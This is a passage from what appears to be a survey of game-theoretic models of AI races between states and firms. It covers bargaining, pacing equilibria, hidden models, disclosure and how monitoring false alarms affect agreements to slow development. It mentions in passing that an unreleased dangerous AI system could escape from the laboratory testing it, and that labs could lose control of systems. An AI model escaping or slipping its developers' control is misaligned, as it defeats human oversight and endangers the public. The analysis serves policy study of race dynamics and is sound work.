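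This encouraging result depends on the head start disappearing as soon as the rival speeds up. It also assumes that acceleration does not bring AGI closer, since q stays the same whatever the countries do. People who fear a decisive lead would dispute both assumptions. Each round of an ordinary repeated game starts afresh, but research accumulates, so Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and other recent models follow development over time.

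### A long future makes bargaining harder

States face a bargaining problem before they face an enforcement problem, because nearly every treaty could take many forms and states disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore argues that political scientists had spent too much effort asking whether each international problem resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma or some other two-by-two game.

In his model, states bargain first and then enforce the deal. Two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Both hold out, suffering the losses from not cooperating, until one concedes. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal, with grim trigger as the punishment. The deal is enforceable under the condition derived above, adapted to continuous time and to include the detection delay.

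A longer future makes agreements easier to enforce but delays reaching them. A state that expects a deal to last for decades gains more from better terms and loses relatively little by waiting another year. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is worth 1 more per year than the worse one, and each state loses 5 per year while there is no deal. In the least efficient equilibrium, the average delay is one year with a discount rate of 10% a year, and his formula gives five years with a rate of 2%. Greater fear of racing shortens the delay, since doubling the yearly loss from having no agreement halves it.

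Fearon finds that states settle sooner, on average, when the gains from cooperation will be available only briefly. Two governments might therefore reach an agreement sooner as superintelligence approaches, even though the agreement would be harder to enforce by then.

The terms also affect enforcement, because the state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. If the running example's agreement gave one state 2.8 and the other 3.6, rather than 3.2 each, the worse-off state would need a δ of 0.92 instead of 0.85.

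Hard bargaining is also easy to mistake for Deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unconstrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached with the Soviet Union. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A president who refuses to slow AI development because his country is ahead could be reasoning in the same way. His refusal would then be evidence about the terms he expects to get, but only weak evidence that he would reject every agreement.

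The claim that repeated play delays agreement is less secure than the claim that it helps enforce one. Fearon's main model allows only two possible deals, and he acknowledges that the result may change if states can offer compromises. In standard models where states have full information and can propose any deal, they usually agree at once, whatever the discount rate. Long standoffs can reappear when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, which seems true of Washington and Beijing.

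### Why repetition makes things worse in Root's model

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, gives the most pessimistic treatment of repetition. It first models the United States and China in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth, but sabotaging the other side is the dominant strategy, so both do it. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might supply, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which intensifies the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous systems.

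Repetition alone cannot worsen the rivalry between states. Something must also carry over from one round to the next. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, states can always ignore the past and defect in every round, which leaves them no worse off per round than in the single game. Extra rounds may add cooperative equilibria, but they don't remove any existing incentive to cooperate.

The wonder weapons are the most likely cause. Suppose that one period of undetected cheating in the running example brought a chance w of permanent dominance, worth 7.6 in every later period. With δ = 0.9, cooperation would be stable only if w were below about 6%. If w were above 15%, no amount of patience would make it stable, because a patient state also cares more about permanent dominance. A known final round could explain why Root's states keep sabotaging each other, but not why they compete harder than in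 a single game.

Abraham and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because they assume the opposite. In their model, a head start lasts only until the rival responds, and the shared catastrophe cost applies from the start. The two RAND papers therefore disagree less about repetition than about whether an early lead can become permanent.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cumulative risk helps cooperation because a long race can leave both sides worse off even when each round is worthwhile on its own. The same reasoning probably applies to Root's model.

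A shared danger does not always deter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players decide how valuable AGI must be before they deploy it. The cost of a disaster does not affect their decision, because each player faces the same chance of disaster whether it deploys or waits. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a failed first strike brings retaliation. An attack is then justified only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. A larger D therefore raises the threshold for attacking.

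The prospect of a worse catastrophe gives a state more reason to wait only if waiting makes the catastrophe less likely. Waiting can do so if the rival holds back in response, which conditional strategies such as grim trigger are meant to encourage, but not if the rival will deploy regardless.

### Choosing a punishment

Under grim trigger, a state responds to a breach by resuming the race permanently. The threat is credible in one respect, because racing is each state's best reply to a rival that races. But a permanent race also lowers the punisher's own payoff by 0.8 per period in the running example. Both states would therefore want to forgive a breach and start again, and a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

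The injured state must also remain able to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines bargains in which a leader compensates a laggard for staying out of a technology race. Once the laggard has fallen far enough behind, the leader has no reason to keep compensating it, and a laggard that foresees this will reject the offer. Sharing some of the leader's technology can solve this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. In exchange, the leader has to accept a narrower lead, which a government seeking dominance would refuse.

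Sanctions could make a breach less attractive without relying on the race itself. A penalty of 2 per period after detection would cut the patience threshold in the running example from 0.85 to 0.61. Sanctions would do little to deter a state that expected to win before they took effect.

Sabotage works faster than punishment in later rounds. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which any state that bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. This threat directly lowers the expected payoff from cheating, so it could work even in a single game or just before the end of a race. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability m and leaves the cheat with P instead of T. Cheating stops being worthwhile once m reaches (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the minimum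 discount factor needed to sustain cooperation in the repeated game. An 85% chance of successful sabotage therefore deters cheating as well as a discount factor of 0.85 does in that game.

But sabotage is the punishment in this proposal, whereas in Root's model it is the defection. If a state would gain from sabotaging even a rival that kept to the limits, keeping to them would offer no protection. The threat deters only if the attacker can tell a breach from compliance, has good reason to leave a compliant rival alone, and is willing to attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of the idea, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

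Whichever punishment they choose, the states have to agree on what triggers it. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks suggests that they define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. This would reduce the risk of one side mistaking a punishment for a fresh attack. It would also help both sides coordinate on the same equilibrium when several are possible.

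## Models in which capability and danger build up over time

In AI development, capabilities and dangers carry over from one period to the next, whereas an ordinary repeated game starts afresh each time. A state that broke an agreement last year would start this year with better systems, and if those systems were dangerous, everyone would still be living with the danger. Stafford and Trager criticize repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out the weapons or knowledge that states carry over.

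In a stochastic game, payoffs depend on conditions that change over time and that the players' choices affect. Folk theorems exist for these games too, but according to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), the usual ones assume that the starting conditions make little difference in the long run. An AI race probably violates that assumption, because nobody can undo an extinction and a large lead might never close. So although patient governments could sustain almost any arrangement in an ordinary repeated game, we can't assume they could in an AI race.

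### A race against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two profit-maximising firms whose capabilities persist over time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier". They say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

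Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that paces develops at speed g and stays exactly on the threshold.

Only the leader's capability affects the danger. There is no risk while the leader is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ, the chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk until safety has caught up, because the dangerous systems still exist. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that stopping is irreversible and ends the risk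 at once.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits of exp(αA − βB). A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the firms run the risk of disaster. The extra growth is worth the risk only if the hazard is below

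(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5.

Now suppose that one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up 0.5 units of capability per unit of time, and its rival gives up nothing. Its profits then grow more slowly by

(1 − g)α = 1.0,

so it will keep racing unless the hazard is above 1.0.

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value. In one of their examples, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance. After one unit of time, two racing firms are 0.5 above the threshold and face a hazard of 3.2, but the effective hazard is only 0.9. Later periods have little effect on it because the firms discount them and might not survive that long.

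Their first theorem uses the two cutoffs to divide the possibilities into three regions. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both are stable, and both firms prefer pacing. Above 1.0, pacing is stable and racing is not.

These danger levels are high. If one unit of time is five years, the cutoffs are about 10% and 20% a year, so the firms would race despite a risk of almost 10% a year, because they lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider social losses would find pacing easier. Governments should have lower cutoffs for the same reason, unless they value being ahead much more than firms do.

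### What the ability to respond changes

Fudenberg and Koh mostly use two definitions of stability. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player's choices depend only on the current situation (here, the two capabilities and the safety threshold).

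In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing carries over between periods, so players who ignore the past can only defect. Stafford and Trager therefore prefer strategies with memory, which allow punishment. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that starts racing gains a visible lead, and its rival can respond to that lead without remembering how it arose. Pacing is one of the Markov perfect equilibria in their first theorem, meaning equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current state.

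To see how much this ability to respond matters, suppose instead that each firm had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever. With a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula gives these values for two firms that start level on the threshold:

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if firms choose once | Stable if they can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
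| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's Dilemma | racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag Hunt | pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that could commit to racing against a pacing rival would gain by doing so, unless the rival saw it accelerate and immediately did the same. Like repetition, quick responses can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something close to a Stag Hunt, but they don't help in Deadlock.

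The game can also change as the danger grows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, if each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, the game depends on the risk accumulated over an unsafe race. It starts as Deadlock and becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma above about 13%, when both players prefer mutual safety to mutual unsafety. At 51.5% mutual safety becomes stable, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Above 92.1% mutual unsafety is no longer stable, and the game becomes Harmony.

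### Why a leader might wait

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This does no harm, because only the leader can push the frontier past the threshold. The leader can therefore make both firms safe by slowing down, and both pace once the follower has caught up. The leader loses its lead but avoids the risk of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. Racing forever is worth 0.345 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit. Waiting is worth 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and, by their formulas, about 0.370 if the follower paces after catching up. Waiting is therefore better for the leader if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to pace.

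In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a bigger lead makes the leader less willing to wait, because it has more to lose. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader on the threshold will wait only if its lead raises its profits by less than 34%. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 4%. Roussel and colleagues found the opposite, that a clear leader may pause while the laggard races, because their race has a finish line that a strong leader will probably reach first anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, and a leader profits from its lead only while it keeps it.

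Timing also affects whether firms pause. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or roughly seven months if a unit is five years. If safety is further behind, they race forever, even in the equilibrium where they would have paced from the threshold, because during a late pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger. This is probably the model's most important result for governments, because it suggests that they could miss the chance to agree if they wait until AI is obviously dangerous.

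### What the threat of a race adds

If the firms can remember past play, they can also use grim trigger to enforce pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's third proposition covers cases where the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Racing is then itself an equilibrium, which makes the threat to race credible. In these cases, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both firms prefer it to a mutual race at every level of capability they would later reach.

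With the profit formula above, this condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so memory does not widen the range of hazards at which the firms can pace forever. There is also no separate patience threshold like the 0.85 in the running example, because a rival that responds instantly gives a firm that cheats no time to profit.

The words "at every level" matter if the rewards are uneven. If an advance close to AGI brought profits so large that racing became better than pacing from then on, permanent pacing would be impossible even today, although the firms might still manage some temporary restraint.

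Memory also allows more complicated arrangements, such as taking turns to develop. The firms may do better by taking turns than by pacing, but only if r + λ is below α, where r is the discount rate. The worked example does not meet this condition, because r is 3 and α is 2. At low hazards, the firms race in every subgame perfect equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough. In the worked example, this would require r plus the effective hazard to exceed 5, so a more complicated arrangement remains possible, though permanent pacing does not.

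### Hidden models

AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

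If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot pace with any lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can pace with any lag. In between, the lag must be short enough. If the hazard is constant, the condition has the same form as the one for detection delay in an ordinary repeated game:

exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)L) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the worked example with r = 3, this gives:

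| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable | If one unit of time is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 months |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 16 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 3 years |
| 1.0 or more | any | any |

The durations are only illustrative, and more patient firms could tolerate longer lags. But the table shows that transparency matters most when pacing is slightly better than racing. A lasting lead also lowers the limit. If the cheat's lead vanished as soon as its rival found out, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, the limit at a hazard of 0.9 would be about 1.06 instead of 0.61.

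Fudenberg and Koh test only for Nash equilibrium here, and joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, however dangerous it is. So the firms could still end up racing even where secrecy can't eliminate the pacing equilibrium.

Their assumption that an unreleased model creates no risk is doubtful, since a dangerous system could escape from the laboratory testing it. Including that risk would make secret racing less attractive. However, an unreleased model could also speed up its owner's research, producing a lead larger than (1 − g)L. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track companies' internal progress. Governments would probably find it much harder to admit a rival's inspectors.

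### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, there is no danger.

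Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity" and assume it is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose the states are level and both plan to wait until the technology is safe. Each has an even chance of losing, so waiting costs e/2 on average. If one state deploys a version early, there is a probability s that this settles the race, including a probability d that it does so through a disaster. Waiting is stable if

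s × e/2 ≤ d

for every version that the state could deploy. If a weaker version has a 50% chance of settling the race and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, for example, the states will wait only if losing is at most a fifth as bad as a disaster. This also requires the more powerful version to be too risky to tempt them.

It follows that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Further reductions would lower that chance, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version they can.

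A laggard with little chance of success will wait, and catching up could make it more willing to gamble. But a very hostile laggard whose inferior technology might work may gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it is level, so a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. This makes it hard to say in general whether a larger American lead would make the world safer. A larger lead could cause China to wait if it left no hope of winning, or to gamble if it left a desperate last chance.

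*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much more pessimistic about waiting, partly because it assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. Sharing the prize, as it proposes, would make coming second less bad, which amounts to lowering enmity (e) in Stafford and colleagues' model. In that model, lowering enmity never raises the lowest achievable risk, but improving safety can.

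### Paying a laggard with knowledge

In Stafford and Trager's draft on an international agency, states also have lasting stocks of knowledge, but they can make a deal. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older piece of knowledge for each new discovery the leader makes. This keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

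In one example, the deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. At three or more, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make the deal more likely. When they cut the loser's penalty from 4 per period to 1, the leader refused the deal at every gap because it no longer had much to fear from a race.

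The deal can sometimes survive without inspections. A laggard that researches in secret must pay for the research, can't openly use the results, and will be exposed if it causes an accident. Cheating is therefore unattractive if transformative AI is far away or if accidents are likely and severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead promise one transfer every few periods. But the leader might go that long without a new discovery to share, and the laggard would mistake this for cheating.

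This deal restrains only the laggard, while the leader continues towards transformative AI. That may be acceptable to a state with little chance of winning, but China's models are close to America's, and the Chinese government would have to give up hope of building transformative AI first. In the model, accident risk falls only because one state does research instead of two. If the main danger is that the leader will lose control of its own system, the deal does little to reduce it.

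### Two players, automatic safety progress and a known danger

Fudenberg and Koh's main results are for exactly two firms. With three, a leader that slowed down would need both followers to pace after catching up, and if either refused, the race could restart. Stafford and colleagues extend their model to more states and find that their two main results still hold. In the extended model, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a tie or a race with a single leader. However, they suspect that additional competitors would increase the risk if they could all see each other's research.

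These models take the pace of safety improvement as given. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and states in both 2022 papers learn at a fixed rate. In reality, companies and governments decide how much to spend on safety research, and rivals may benefit from the results without paying for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes underinvestment in safety as a familiar effect of competition.

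The effect of safety research also depends on its type. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, raising the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, this would change the only stable outcome from racing to pacing. But research that made it less dangerous to exceed the threshold could lead firms to race. If it cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.45 while the threshold's speed stayed at 0.5, the firms could no longer pace forever, and if they raced forever instead, a disaster would be certain to happen eventually.

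The firms also agree on how dangerous the technology is and know exactly where the threshold lies. Suppose instead that one government put the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. The more worried government would be willing to pace, but the other would expect to do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Permanent pacing therefore requires even the less worried government to believe the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

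## Not knowing how far ahead a rival is or whether it cheats

In most of the models so far, each state can see how capable its rival is and, sooner or later, what it is doing. Real governments often have to guess at both. Better information usually makes cheating easier to deter, but telling rivals how capable they are can make a race more dangerous.

### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with safety level s succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success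 at 1 − η, where η is its enmity towards the other teams. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

For two teams, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk if μ = 2 and η = 1 | Disaster risk if μ = 1 and η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | μ/(2η) | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(1 + η) | 33% | 56% |
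| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ/η | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to take risks, so it takes the precautions that suit an average team. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The stronger team always wins in this case, so the outcome is dangerous only when both are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions if the other team is close behind.

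As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², but the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Disclosure therefore adds to the danger when capability matters a great deal. It reduces the danger when enmity and μ are lower, as in the last column. More competitors usually increase the danger, but if teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams can reduce it by making a weak team less likely to win.

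In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the first row, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now have far more evidence about what their resources can achieve, so governments can realistically choose only between the second and third rows.

### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the same payoffs for two states but added luck. If a state's capability minus its safety exceeds its rival's by k, it wins with probability

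1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

The race's decisiveness, m, measures how much a lead, rather than luck, determines the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m approaches infinity, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

Each state weighs the value of a safe victory against its chance of winning. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable. An extra unit of safety raises a state's payoff by 1/2, because it wins half the time. But it also lowers the state's chance of winning by m/4, and winning is worth ηs more than losing. The two effects balance when

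s = 2/(mη),

or at full safety if this is above 1. There is no such simple formula for unequal states, but solving the equations numerically for η = 0.9 gives these disaster risks when capabilities are public:

| Decisiveness, m | Evenly matched states | One state ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% |
| No luck | 100% | 44% |

Disclosure lets the states see whether they are close or far apart. If they are far apart they can relax, but if they are close they have more reason to cut corners on safety. That incentive is strongest in a decisive race, where a small sacrifice of safety can determine who wins.

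In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. The simulations use μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, values at which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 50% for both kinds of information. Other values would move the threshold. In both models, total ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, so states never make the race safer by learning their own strength.

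Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take and was putting speed ahead of safety. Disclosure that is harmless early in a race could therefore be dangerous near the end.

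AI development is probably quite decisive now, because developers have a reasonable idea of what they will gain from more computing power. Because American and Chinese models are so close in capability, disclosure could do a lot of harm, although it would reveal something new only about unreleased models.

The Cold War cases in the paper give the theory mixed support. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in the space race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. This fits the prediction that close rivals race harder once they know they are close. The missile race fits less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States rushed to build missiles because it wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and that accurate information might have prevented the rush. The United States discovered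 its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after learning the truth.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care, because each controls a smaller share of the total risk. This version seems closer to AI, because two laboratories could each lose control of a system before either wins.

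### When a state can see its rival stop

States in these two models choose their safety levels once, so they cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can respond but may not know whether their rival is still racing. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Profits have the same form as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's.

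If the hazard is higher than α, a firm whose rival has stopped will want to stop too, because further progress isn't worth the risk. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at once in every equilibrium, because either could stop first, knowing that the other would follow.

News that a firm has stopped may take time to reach its rival, however, just as a deployment lag hides progress in the other paper. In one example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. For each unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. Stopping together is worth so much that a firm would stop first even if the news took 15 units of time, on average, to arrive, which would give it only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster.

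If the news is slower still, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, alongside stopping together. If it is faster, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. When the news is very fast, this preference delays stopping only briefly.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. The effect of faster news now depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the example gives these results:

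| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | The firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, so rational firms no longer always race |

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped racing at first destroys cooperation. A firm that expects to hear quickly loses little by waiting, so it keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first, in the hope that the rival will follow, becomes the better choice only when the news arrives even faster.

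In this example, the harmful effect appears only if the firms think there is about a 7% to 12% chance that their rival is rational. But with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the same formulas give a range of about 57% to 70%, which seems a more plausible level of trust between wary governments.

The assumption that nobody can restart fits governments poorly, since they could resume a paused programme. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat to resume could help the firms stop earlier, because each would have something to lose by continuing. It could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

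These models reach different conclusions about transparency largely because their players learn different facts. In the first two, states learn about each other's capabilities and can use this only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can stop in return. Publishing the test scores of secret AI models would give rivals information about capabilities, while confirming that a data centre has halted a training run would tell them that a developer has stopped.

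An inspection to check whether a state is cheating could easily also reveal how far ahead it is. A state may also have military reasons to keep its capabilities secret. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) note in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that revealing its weapons makes a state more vulnerable if war breaks out. Close rivals should therefore prefer inspections that confirm compliance and reveal as little else as possible.

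### Punishment after an innocent mistake

Even an inspection system designed only to check compliance will make mistakes, because signs such as electricity use are ambiguous. If monitors sometimes accuse a state that has complied, its rival has to decide whether to respond.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel. Firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but they cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

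In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and all of them know it, so a low price shows only that demand was weak. The firms must still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each could gain by secretly producing more, and the agreement would collapse. The punishment is credible for the same reason as in grim trigger.

In one of Green and Porter's examples, a cartel has a 2.5% chance each week of a low price, which is followed by ten weeks of competition. The cartel would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of its time fighting price wars, even though nobody broke the rules. These figures roughly match Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. The price wars helped hold the cartel together, though an outsider might take them as proof that it was failing.

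An AI agreement could go through similar cycles. Renewed racing would not prove that either government had cheated or that the agreement had failed for good. But it would be much more dangerous than a price war, because a system built during a short race might cause a disaster or give one side a permanent lead.

### How many false alarms cooperation can survive

The running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2) shows how much damage false alarms can do. Suppose δ is 0.95 and monitors watch one state. In each period, they raise an alarm with probability d if the state has cheated and e if it has complied. Any alarm sets off grim trigger, so both states race permanently from the next period.

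While the agreement lasts, a complying state gets R − P more per period than it would in a race, and the agreement survives each period with probability 1 − e. Its total value to the state, compared with a permanent race, is

(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

By cheating once, the state gains T − R immediately but raises the chance of losing the agreement by d − e. It therefore complies if

δ(d − e)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − e)) ≥ T − R.

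The right-hand side is 4.4. If monitors catch cheating 90% of the time, the left-hand side takes these values:

| False alarms per period | Average wait for the first one | Expected future loss from cheating | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none ever occurs | 13.7 | yes |
| 2% | 50 periods | 9.7 | yes |
| 5% | 20 periods | 6.6 | yes |
| 10% | 10 periods | 4.2 | no |

The limit is about 9.4%. False alarms weaken deterrence by narrowing the difference between the risks of complying and cheating, and by shortening the agreement's expected life, which makes it less valuable. The second effect is severe here because cooperation is worth only 0.8 per period.

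Monitoring both states makes the problem worse, because a false alarm about either one ends the agreement. If the two alarms are independent, a false-alarm rate of 5% for each state reduces the expected loss from cheating to 4.3, slightly less than the gain. So a monitoring system that is accurate enough for one state can fail to deter cheating when it monitors both.

More sensitive monitoring doesn't always help, because monitors who react to weaker evidence catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent states. In the one-sided example, a cautious system that caught 70% of cheating with a 1% false-alarm rate would give a cheater an expected loss of 8.8, compared with 6.6 under the system with rates of 90% and 5%. An agreement with a severe and permanent punishment therefore needs a high standard of proof.

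### Shorter and more gradual responses

Permanent punishment has another obvious drawback. If false alarms are possible at all, one will eventually happen and end the agreement, however faithfully both states have complied. A temporary punishment lets them start again. If an alarm leads to L periods of racing, the condition becomes

δ(d − e)(1 − δᴸ)(R − P)/(1 − δ + δe(1 − δᴸ)) ≥ T − R.

With 5% false alarms, the punishment must last at least 14 periods to deter cheating. At that length, the expected loss from cheating is 4.45, barely above the gain of 4.4, compared with 6.6 under grim trigger. But the agreement is worth 10.8 more to the state than a permanent race, compared with 8.2 more under grim trigger, and the states cooperate about 59% of the time in the long run.

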